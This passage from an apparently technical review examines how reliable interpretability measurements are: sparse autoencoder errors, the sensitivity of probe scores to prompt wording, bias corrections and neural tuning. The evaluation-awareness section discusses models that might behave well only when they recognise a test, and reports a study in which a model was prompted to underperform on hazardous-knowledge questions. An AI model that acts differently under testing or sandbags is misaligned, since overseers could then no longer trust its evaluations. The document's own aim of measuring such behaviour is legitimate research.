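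They then checked whether the model used that contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. Once they removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the part of the latent that had absorbed it.

To count such cases, they used

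absorption rate = (number of absorptions) / (number of words the probe classified correctly as having the letter)

A case counts as an absorption only if all the main latents for the letter are zero while the probe is right. The latent with the largest effect on the answer must also point at least slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.025, and its effect must clearly exceed that of the next latent. An autoencoder sometimes has separate main latents for the capital and small forms of a letter, which is harmless if the researcher notices it.

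The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. It probably understates the problem, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the information. The method also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has already moved the information about the first letter to the position where the model answers.

A researcher who looked only at the latents might conclude that the model does not represent the fact that "short" starts with S. The probe, the model's spelling and the intervention all contradict this, so the missing activation is a reading error. If it were a feature error, the probe would probably miss the letter too, and the model would tend to misspell the word.

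Some design changes reduce absorption. In the artificial tests, forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same directions removed it, but made reconstruction worse when features overlapped. Matryoshka autoencoders require small subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, so the general latents have to work without the specific ones. But *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that these autoencoders suffer more from hedging, a different error in which an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features together. This happens because the small subsets behave like very narrow autoencoders.

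### Too few active latents

Researchers choose a sparse autoencoder's L0, the number of latents active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an autoencoder trained with the wrong L0 learns incorrect directions, although many papers treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. They generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained Batch Top-k autoencoders with different values of L0.

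The autoencoder learned the features exactly at 11. Many latents were still correct at 18, but every latent mixed several features at 5.

An autoencoder built with the correct directions and limited to 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. With 11 features present, 5 correct latents leave out the rest entirely. A latent that includes a little of the features that usually accompany its own recovers some of them on average.

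If two features tend to occur together, the mixing gives each one's latent a positive component of the other, and if they tend to exclude each other, the component is negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry with a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter. Someone who mistook that latent's direction for the network's own direction for French poetry would wrongly infer that the network relates the two topics.

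Better reconstruction at a given sparsity is therefore not evidence of better readings. On common comparison plots, the correct autoencoder would have ranked below the trained one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average similarity between the latents' directions, because mixing makes the directions more alike. In their artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 it indicated agreed with the L0 at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have an L0 that is too low.

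The number of active latents at the start of training also matters. Autoencoders that started with too many and came down to 11 still learned the correct features, but those that started with too few did not fully recover.

### Planted features on a larger scale

In tests with known features, any difference between a latent's value and the planted value is a reading error. Small tests may not resemble a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768-dimensional activations. Some features imply others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", some exclude each other, and a few are much more common than the rest. On average, 34 are active at once.

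They trained five designs of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, which is fewer than the number of features, because autoencoders for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. None recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders had the most accurate latents despite poor reconstructions. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which select latents one after another, had good reconstructions but inaccurate latents. Other researchers had found the same pattern in real language models, which is some evidence that the artificial data are realistic.

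All the planted features lie along straight directions, the arrangement autoencoders are designed for. A design that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a real model, but passing doesn't rule out errors on features such as the curved character count.

Researchers can use the same data to test their quality measures for comparing autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets up this test with 35 trained autoencoders, three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one that returns the planted values. A sound measure should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones last.

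### Autoencoders or probes

Another check is to train the autoencoder again. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. The network is the same both times, so none of this disagreement can be feature error. Some of it may be harmless if each autoencoder has found a different part of a large set of real features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to appear in both.

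When someone can already label a concept, a simple probe usually detects it at least as well as an autoencoder latent does. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) cites evaluations in which latents did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting known properties. Barez and colleagues suggest that probes and other methods trained on labels may be more reliable for such concepts. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it is trained on labels for the property being tested and the autoencoder is not.

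Autoencoders are more useful for finding features that nobody thought to look for, but missed examples are also hardest to notice in these cases. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the example of a latent that seems to track deception, where nobody would know without labels which kinds of deception leave it at zero. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label some new examples, fit a probe to them and examine the cases where the probe responds but the latent does not.

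## Evaluation-awareness scores that depend on the prompt

A language model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor way to measure evaluation awareness, because the question suggests a test. Some researchers therefore look for evaluation awareness in the model's activations. Their method is similar to the one used to find truth directions, but they also compare the resulting scores between models. Those scores depend heavily on the wording of a few prompts.

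### How the score is made

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One of their prompts is a question about whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, with the answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". They ran each question once with each answer filled in and recorded the activations at the answer. They subtracted the average activation for answers that indicate ordinary use from the average for answers that indicate a test. This calculation, the same as in mass-mean probing, gives one direction per layer. To score the directions, they used separate prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labeled as a test or as ordinary use. For each prompt, they projected every token's activations onto the direction and averaged the results. At the best layer, the AUROC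 was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length.

Later studies turned this into a score for comparing models:

score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

The absolute value is there because a direction separates tests from ordinary prompts equally well whether it ranks every test above every ordinary prompt or below.

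Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, scored 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models scored higher. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, scored 11 models and found that larger models did not consistently score higher. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest.

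### Changing only the framing

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much these scores depend on the prompts used to build the direction. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, put the same task text inside each, and paired every test framing with every ordinary-use framing, which gave 36 pairs. For the main analysis, Noël built a direction from each pair in each of four Qwen2.5 models and scored every direction on the same 400 prompts.

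In one of the test framings, the model is told that an oversight team is watching the session. The table shows the scores Noël got by contrasting this framing with three different descriptions of ordinary use. The correlations are with the logarithm of model size.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
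| A service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they used the agent framing, and that it shrinks if they used the chat framing, although the negative correlation comes entirely from the smallest model's high score. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Every test framing produced both positive and negative correlations, depending on what it was paired with.

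A model's activations on the 400 scored prompts are the same for every pair of framings used to build the direction. The differences among its 36 scores therefore come from the directions, which depend on both the wording of the framings and how the model responds to that wording.

A correlation across four models could easily be noise. If every sign were a coin toss, there would be an 83% chance that all six test framings produced both signs. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts into random halves and calculated the slope of score against size separately in each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard adjustment for the smaller number of prompts. So the slope for a given pair of framings is not due to chance in which prompts were scored, but it may still be due to the choice of models, because both halves used the same four.

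Noël then repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Both positive and negative correlations appeared again, but positive ones were more common, at 67% of pairs for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2.

The directions also differed between pairs of framings. Two directions built from the same pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all pairs. If the models have a general signal for being tested, it should be in that common part.

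### Generalizability theory

Psychologists have long dealt with scores that depend on the measurement procedure. For example, a teacher's score on an assessment depends on the questions and on who marks the answers. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in such scores among its sources. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) applies it to such an assessment. The teachers are the object of measurement, and the questions and markers are facets, meaning conditions that could have been different. A generalizability study estimates the variance from each source. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable scores would be under another design, such as one with more markers.

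In Noël's study, the models are the object of measurement, and the facets are the pairs of framings and the blocks of scored prompts, or items. Four variance components affect how reliably the scores rank the models:

- σ²_m comes from differences between models that persist across framings and items.
- σ²_mw comes from differences between models that change with the framings.
- σ²_mi comes from differences between models that change with the items.
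- σ²_res is what remains.

If a researcher averages the scores over k pairs of framings and n blocks of items, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(k · n))

Like the reliability ratio in the line-length example, it is the share of the variance that reflects what the researcher wants to compare. A framing that raises every model's score by the same amount does not affect it, because the models' ranking stays the same.

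Suppose the four components are 1, 8, 0.5 and 1, in the order listed. The coefficient then depends on the design as follows:

| Pairs of framings (k) | Blocks of items (n) | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.67 |

With unlimited items, the terms 0.5/n and 1/(k · n) go to zero, but the 8 stays in the denominator as long as there is only one pair of framings.

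Scoring more items cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of framings. Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one pair of framings and 0.10 with another, while model B scores 0.10 with the first pair and 0.20 with the second. More items would make all four scores more precise, but the two pairs would still rank the models in opposite orders. With a single pair, the error is systematic because it is the same on every item. Averaging over k pairs turns it into a random error that shrinks as k grows.

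### How little of the variance belongs to the models

Noël found that differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Eρ² was 0.018 with one pair of framings, as in current practice. The component σ²_mw was 13.4 times as large as σ²_mi, so using unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021. Using unlimited pairs of framings with the same number of items as in the study would raise it to 0.541.

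That is still below 0.80, a conventional standard for reliability. Noël calculates that about nine pairs would reach it if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest. For OLMo-2, the variance Noël measured implies a similar number, ten. These figures may be optimistic because they treat the pairs as independent, but the 36 pairs share only 12 framings. Accounting for the shared framings lowers the coefficient for the whole Qwen2.5 design from 0.629 to 0.257.

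The model's share of the variance can be as low as 0.8% either because the framings change the scores a lot or because the models hardly differ. Averaged over all 36 pairs, the scores of the four Qwen2.5 models span only 0.023. If these models are about equally aware of tests, even a good instrument would show little variance between them. The model's share was higher in the other families, at 3.2% in Qwen3 (Eρ² = 0.067) and 13.1% in OLMo-2 (Eρ² = 0.263), but σ²_mw was larger than σ²_m in all three families.

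Coefficients based on so few models are also very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to the safety scores of five models and obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Noël's main analysis uses four models and gives no interval.

### Choices that nobody wrote down

Published descriptions of the method also leave out details that affect the score. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description. They differed in which layers they counted, whether they included blank tokens in the average, whether they cut off long prompts, and which characters marked the end of a line. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. During the project, changing only the line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

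Chaudhary and colleagues had found a similar effect with chat templates, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default template than with two alternatives. The scores can therefore change even when the model and the scored items stay the same, so they lack what Žliobaitė calls measurement stability.

### Control tasks

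A high score may also reflect the method more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check this for ordinary probes. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

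selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* suggests thinking of probes as craftspeople rather than as thermometers, the comparison Alain and Bengio had used, because a probe's results depend on what it can learn as well as on the representation it is given.

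Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to the design of the control task. It gives each word a fixed label, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control a poor match for the real task.

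### Directions without content

Almost any direction will get an evaluation-awareness score above zero, because the score takes the best of 24 or more layers and counts separation of either sign. Memorisation is not the cause, because the directions are not fitted to the prompts used to score them.

The scored prompts are also easy to separate. Those labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as ordinary use are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choices" indicated a test, and words such as "write" ordinary use. Because the classifier learned from the labels and the directions do not, its score doesn't show that it performs better than they do. But it does show that a direction could separate the prompts by their format, without any information about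 testing.

Noël then adapted the control task to directions, using the question set that Manek had released. For question i, let aᵢ be the activation with the answer that indicates a test and bᵢ the activation with the other answer. The control direction is

d = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where N is the number of questions and each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Swapping the answers for about half the questions largely cancels whatever distinguishes "test" from "ordinary use". The model, the questions and the scoring stay the same.

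For the four Qwen2.5 models, these content-free control directions had average scores of 70% to 116% of the published ones. The range covers two prompt layouts, because Manek's released code contains both and there is no record of which one produced the published results. The 0.5B model's published score is 0.211, and its control directions averaged 0.148 with one layout and 0.206 with the other. The 7B model's published score of 0.190 was below the control average with both layouts. The published score exceeded the control average by at least two standard deviations in only three of the eight combinations of model and layout.

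Nguyen and colleagues had also tried random directions, which seemed to do no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.517. But they tested these directions on a single layer, without choosing the best layer for them. A random direction is also as likely to rank tests low as high, so the average AUROC of many random directions will be close to 0.5 even if each one separates the prompts fairly well.

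Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of format separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and chat requests, classified 94.5% of real requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format, but none of the conversational test prompts. When the training examples of both tests and real requests included both formats, the probe classified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and 100% of the conversational test prompts as tests. Balanced training had also helped truth probes with negated sentences.

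The new probe may still not detect testing itself. All the conversational test prompts came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use.

### Which earlier claims survived

Noël's reanalysis still found that scores rise with model size, as Chaudhary and colleagues had reported. Choosing the best of many layers raises every score, but subtracting an estimate of this advantage lowered the correlation with size only from +0.600 to +0.561. This was a weak test, because Noël did not vary the prompts or compare the scores with those of directions without content, which would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters.

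Manek's main claim was that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. When Noël resampled the scored prompts, the best layer ranged over 26% of the network's depth in the median model and up to 83% in one, because many layers score almost equally well. The shift with model size may be real, but the best layer's position varies too much to establish it.

Noël also attributes the two studies' opposite trends to their choice of prompts, but this is doubtful because both studies describe building their directions from the same 203 questions, which came from Nguyen and colleagues. The studies tested different models, which probably explains at least part of the disagreement. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis, partly because they suspected that it had seen test data in training. In their appendix, Qwen's scores did not rise with size, which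 agrees with Manek's results. Noël's data do show that the pattern in Qwen is fragile, since the smaller models outscored the larger ones with exactly half of the 36 pairs.

### Were the framings too varied?

The correlations from −0.99 to +0.94 matter because they came from framings that researchers might use. An agent at work, a service behind an app and a private chat are all reasonable descriptions of ordinary use, and exchanging one for another was enough to reverse the trend. Noël defends the framings by pointing out that the published correlations of both earlier studies fall within this range, but that is weaker support because the range covers nearly every possible correlation.

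Even so, 12 framings by one author are not a random sample of what researchers would write, and another set could give quite different variance components. Noël's framings are also whole paragraphs around a task, whereas the earlier studies used short questions with the answers filled in. A single task text in Noël's paragraphs gave almost the same direction as the full set (a cosine similarity of 0.99), but a single short question gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.14 to that from the full set of questions. The number of questions used to build a direction therefore matters much more in the earlier method, and Noël's variance shares may not apply to it.

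Noël's paper is a preprint, and its main figures rest on four models from one family. It does not test whether models represent that they are being evaluated. Other evidence suggests some models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of up to 0.83. A model could have this ability even if the directions in its activations are a poor measure of it.

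Nguyen and colleagues tested whether Llama uses such a direction. They prompted the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Shifting the activations along the direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suspect the model does not use this direction when it underperforms on these questions.

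## Estimating a bias and correcting for it

A probe that makes many mistakes can still give a good estimate of how common something is, provided someone has measured how often it is wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a language model's outputs contain a false claim, and a probe on the model's activations flags 30% of 10,000 outputs. The researcher draws another 400 outputs at random from the same source, applies the probe and checks each output by hand. This invented validation sample gives the following counts:

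| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 72 (18%) | 16 (4%) | 88 (22%) |
| No false claim | 52 (13%) | 260 (65%) | 312 (78%) |
| Total | 124 (31%) | 276 (69%) | 400 |

The probe flags 9 percentage points too many outputs in the sample, so its 30% flag rate on the 10,000 outputs is probably too high as well. A standard 95% interval around that rate runs only from 29.1% to 30.9%, because it accounts for chance in which outputs happened to be among the 10,000 but not for the probe's errors.

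The probe classifies 83% of the sample correctly, but accuracy doesn't determine the bias, because misses and false alarms can cancel out. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) lists fifty examples of research in which predictions can replace observations, and shows that high accuracy does not guarantee valid conclusions.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In the validation sample, the probe's sensitivity is 72/88, or 0.818, and its specificity is 260/312, or 0.833. If θ is the true share of outputs with a false claim, the share that the probe flags should be

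p = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With p = 0.30, this gives 0.133/0.652, or about 0.205. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

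The same probe can overstate or understate the true share. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the two kinds of error balance when the true share is

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

which is about 48% for this probe. Below that, there are more false alarms than misses and the flag rate is too high. Above it, the flag rate is too low.

The denominator of the correction, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that flags at random. Here it is 0.65, so a one-point error in the flag rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when J is small.

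### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the average error in the validation sample instead of dividing by J. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for a simple average. With M = 1 for a flag and T = 1 for a false claim, it is

estimate = (average of M over the 10,000) + (average of T − M over the 400)

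This gives 0.30 + (0.22 − 0.31) = 0.21. The standard error is

√(var(T − M)/400 + var(M)/10,000) = √(0.162/400 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.021

The 400 labels alone give an estimate of 0.22, also with a standard error of 0.021. PPI has removed the probe's bias, but the 10,000 flags have added almost no precision. Song and colleagues show that when labels are scarce, PPI is more precise than the labels alone only if var(M) is less than twice the covariance of T and M. This probe barely meets that condition, since var(M) is 0.214 and twice the covariance is 0.224. If the probe were wrong in only 5% of cases (3% false alarms and 2% misses), the standard error would be about 0.012. Reaching that with labels alone would take about 1,200 of them.

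A refinement called PPI++ gets some precision even from the poor probe. The flag rate is 31% in the validation sample and 30% in the large collection, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many false claims. PPI++ chooses how far to adjust for this:

estimate = 0.22 + λ · (0.30 − 0.31)

For this example, λ = 0.50 gives the smallest standard error. All the other estimates can take the same form, with a different λ:

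| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.220 | 0.021 |
| PPI++ | 0.50 | 0.215 | 0.017 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.53 | 0.205 | 0.030 |

With PPI++, the 400 labels give an estimate about as precise as 600 labels would without the probe. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is the least precise because it is the most sensitive to a difference in flag rates, including the part due to chance.

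Rogan-Gladen has the advantage of not relying on the share of false claims in the validation sample. Suppose another collection has false claims in 40% of its outputs, while the probe's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The probe then flags 42.7%. Rogan-Gladen returns the correct 40%, but PPI with the old average error returns 33.7%. Rogan-Gladen also works if the researcher builds the validation sample from equal numbers of true and false cases, which would bias the uncorrected label average and the simple form of PPI.

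Song and colleagues warn against using the same labels both to train a model and to correct it, which they call double-dipping. If the researcher fits the probe to the 400 outputs, its errors will be smaller on them than on other outputs, so the correction will be too small and the interval too narrow. A researcher with few labels can divide them into groups and measure the probe's errors on each group after fitting it to the others.

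PPI can also use the score that a probe usually returns, without a cut-off to turn it into a yes or a no. A cut-off discards the difference between a borderline case and a clear one. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three language models assign texts to categories, and compared using the models' probabilities with using only their single best category. With a PPI-style correction, the probabilities reduced the error of the final estimates in all nine comparisons, by 3% to 21%. Without the correction, they did better in only five. Even if the probabilities were biased, they could still contain information that the correction made usable.

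### Rare traits and silent judges

The formulas need only the probe's output and some labels, so they could be applied to probes of activations. However, a search of preprints found no study that applies either correction to such a probe. The closest studies apply them to language models that classify or judge text, and several of these studies ran into practical limits.

The correction is less reliable for rare traits, because false alarms can outnumber true cases. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs has a trait and the probe's specificity is 0.99. Among 10,000 outputs there are 10 true cases and about 100 false alarms. If the specificity is really 0.989, there are about 10 more false alarms, as many as there are true cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, avoids this problem by applying the correction only within a set of hits, where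 the apparent share of cases is about a thousand times as high as in the whole collection. The corrected figure therefore doesn't cover cases outside the hits.

The correction can also give impossible answers when the flag rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers are similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With these values, any flag rate below 3.2% would give a negative share of similar pairs, so the researchers set such results to zero. To get intervals, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new set of papers and new values for the sensitivity and specificity. This accounts for chance in the 164 pairs, but it still assumes that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

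In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model judging the work of transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of that batch's failure rate is then zero or negative. A flag rate near zero is still informative if the judge's sensitivity on that batch is known, although the study concludes that it is uninformative. If a judge catches one failure in five, 1,000 outputs without a flag make a true failure rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But a judge that could not detect the failures in that batch would also have flagged nothing.

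### When the probe's error rates change

Both corrections assume that the probe makes the same errors in the new collection as in the validation sample. This assumption can fail if, for instance, the new outputs contain more negated sentences, which some truth probes misclassify.

Suppose the specificity falls from 0.83 to 0.75 in a new collection where the true rate is 0.20. The probe now flags

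0.818 · 0.20 + 0.25 · 0.80 = 0.364

With the old specificity, the Rogan-Gladen formula returns about 0.30 when the true rate is 0.20, and its 95% interval, from 0.24 to 0.36, doesn't contain the true rate. PPI with the old average error returns 0.27. You can't detect the problem from the flags, because a true rate of 0.30 with the old specificity would produce the same flag rate.

Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, treat the bias that remains after a correction as a quantity to estimate from experience. They assume that it varies between collections according to a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance γ². For each earlier collection k that has labels, the researcher calculates d_k, the estimate from the probe minus the estimate from the labels. Then

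ρ̂ = average of the d_k

γ̂² = variance of the d_k − average sampling variance of the d_k

The subtraction is necessary because the d_k would differ somewhat by chance even if the bias were constant. If it gives a negative number, γ̂² is set at zero. The 95% interval for the new collection becomes

estimate − ρ̂ ± 1.96 · √(σ² + γ̂²)

where σ is the ordinary standard error of the estimate.

Suppose the researcher has labels for six earlier collections, and the corrected probe estimates were off by +0.10, −0.02, +0.05, −0.05, +0.07 and −0.03. These errors have an average of +0.02 and a variance of 0.0031. If sampling accounts for 0.0010 of that variance, γ̂² is 0.0021. The estimate of 0.30 moves to 0.28, and its interval widens to between 0.17 and 0.39, which now contains the true 0.20. The method allows for errors like those in the earlier collections, but it does not detect that the specificity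 fell in this one.

In simulations, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues varied the relation between the prediction and the true outcome across collections. As the collections grew, unadjusted PPI intervals contained the true value less often, because the sampling error shrank while the leftover bias didn't. The adjustment made coverage more stable. With only a few earlier collections, coverage was still sometimes too low because ρ̂ and γ̂² were uncertain. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the earlier collections reduced this problem.

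They also tested the method on reader comments from 25 online publications, using a text classifier to estimate each publication's share of toxic comments. They left out one publication at a time and checked whether the classifier's 95% interval overlapped the interval from the human labels. The adjustment raised the percentage of intervals that overlapped from 64% to 96%. Overlap is a lenient test, because two intervals can overlap even if one misses the true value. The adjustment also widened the classifier's intervals, from 0.5 to 1.3 times the width of those from the human labels, on average.

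Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct for a change unlike anything in the earlier collections. The researcher needs labels for a range of earlier collections, and the new collection has to resemble them.

### When the labels are wrong

All these methods assume the labels are correct. Suppose the person who checked the 400 outputs noticed only 80% of the false claims and never marked a true claim as false. The labelled share of 22% would then mean a true share of 27.5%. Every estimate in the comparison above would be about 6 points too low, and more labels from the same person wouldn't fix this. Comparing several collections wouldn't reveal the error, because each d_k uses the labels as its reference.

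*AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, shows how much the choice of reference can matter. A model classified 23.3% of the posts as educational. The Rogan-Gladen correction changed this estimate to 19.5% with the study's final labels as the reference, 12.7% with only the first annotator's labels, and 24.0% with only the second's. The 11-point difference between the two annotators' results is larger than the 3.8-point change from correcting with the final labels.

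Correct labels can also mislead if they cover an unrepresentative set of cases. If annotators skip outputs that are hard to check, and false claims are more common among those, false claims will be underrepresented in the labeled outputs. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried, including the simple average of the labels, was biased when a case's chance of being labeled depended on its true value.

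### An internal compass that drifts

The labels in the example describe the outputs, so the corrections remove only the average total error, M − T. Separating the feature's error from the probe's would require reference values for the feature, U, which are usually unavailable.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with head-direction cells, neurons that each fire most when an animal's head points in a particular direction. Together, these cells represent the animal's heading. In the dark, the animal must track its own turns, and small errors add up until this internal heading differs from the real one. Researchers can record the real heading with a camera, but they can't measure the internal one directly.

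Researchers usually plot a neuron's firing rate against the measured heading, which gives its tuning curve. Suppose the true curve, plotted against the internal heading, has the shape of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20°. If the internal heading drifts from the measured one with a standard deviation of 15°, the plotted curve has a width of

√(20² + 15²) = 25°

and its peak is 20% lower. A neuron with 25° tuning and no drift would produce the same curve, as would one with 24° tuning and 7° of drift. The average response of a single neuron therefore can't separate drift from tuning.

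Recording several neurons at the same time can distinguish an error in the internal heading from broad tuning. In the example below, the head points to 60°. Either the tuning is sharp (20°) and the internal heading is at 75°, or the tuning is broad (25°) and the internal heading is correctly at 60°. The numbers are expected spikes per second.

| Neuron's preferred direction | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
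|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp tuning, internal heading 15° off | 6.5 | 15.1 | 20.0 | 15.1 |
| Broad tuning, no drift | 13.4 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 7.8 |

Drift makes all the neurons fire as they would if the head pointed to 75°, whereas broad tuning spreads the activity out but leaves it centred on 60°.

### Errors-in-variables regression

Garon, Keeley and Williams (2026), in *Tracking the Fidelity of Internal Neural Representations with Error-In-Variables Regression*, turned this idea into a statistical model. Errors-in-variables regression is the general name for methods that allow for errors in the explanatory variable, here the heading. If x is the internal heading at some moment and s is the measured heading, the model assumes

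firing of neuron n ~ Poisson(f_n(x))

s ~ von Mises(x, κ)

In the first line, each neuron's spike count varies randomly around a value set by its tuning curve, f_n. The second line uses a von Mises distribution, the equivalent of a normal distribution for angles. Its parameter κ, which the researchers call representational fidelity, measures how closely the internal and measured headings agree. A κ of about 15 corresponds to a drift of 15°, and a κ of 3 to roughly 37°.

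If κ is very large, the model sets the internal heading equal to the measured one, as in an ordinary tuning curve. If κ is close to zero, the model does not use the measured heading and infers a circular arrangement from the neurons alone. For values in between, it uses both. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the likely internal headings at each moment and adjusting the tuning curves to fit them.

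Garon and colleagues choose κ by cross-validation, fitting the model with many values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data. In simulations with 30 neurons and 1,000 time steps, this recovered values close to the true κ of 0.5, 3 or 8, along with the tuning curves and the internal heading. They generated the simulated data from the same model they fitted, so these results don't show how well the method works when its assumptions are wrong.

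### Mice in the dark and rats in an arena

The researchers then applied the model to recordings from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a brain region with many head-direction cells. The data covered 13 sessions with five mice, with 18 to 256 neurons per session. The mice explored an arena first in the light and then in the dark. Finally, the experimenters held each mouse's head still while the mouse moved a floating platform under its feet. The mouse could still see, but its inner ear no longer registered any turning.

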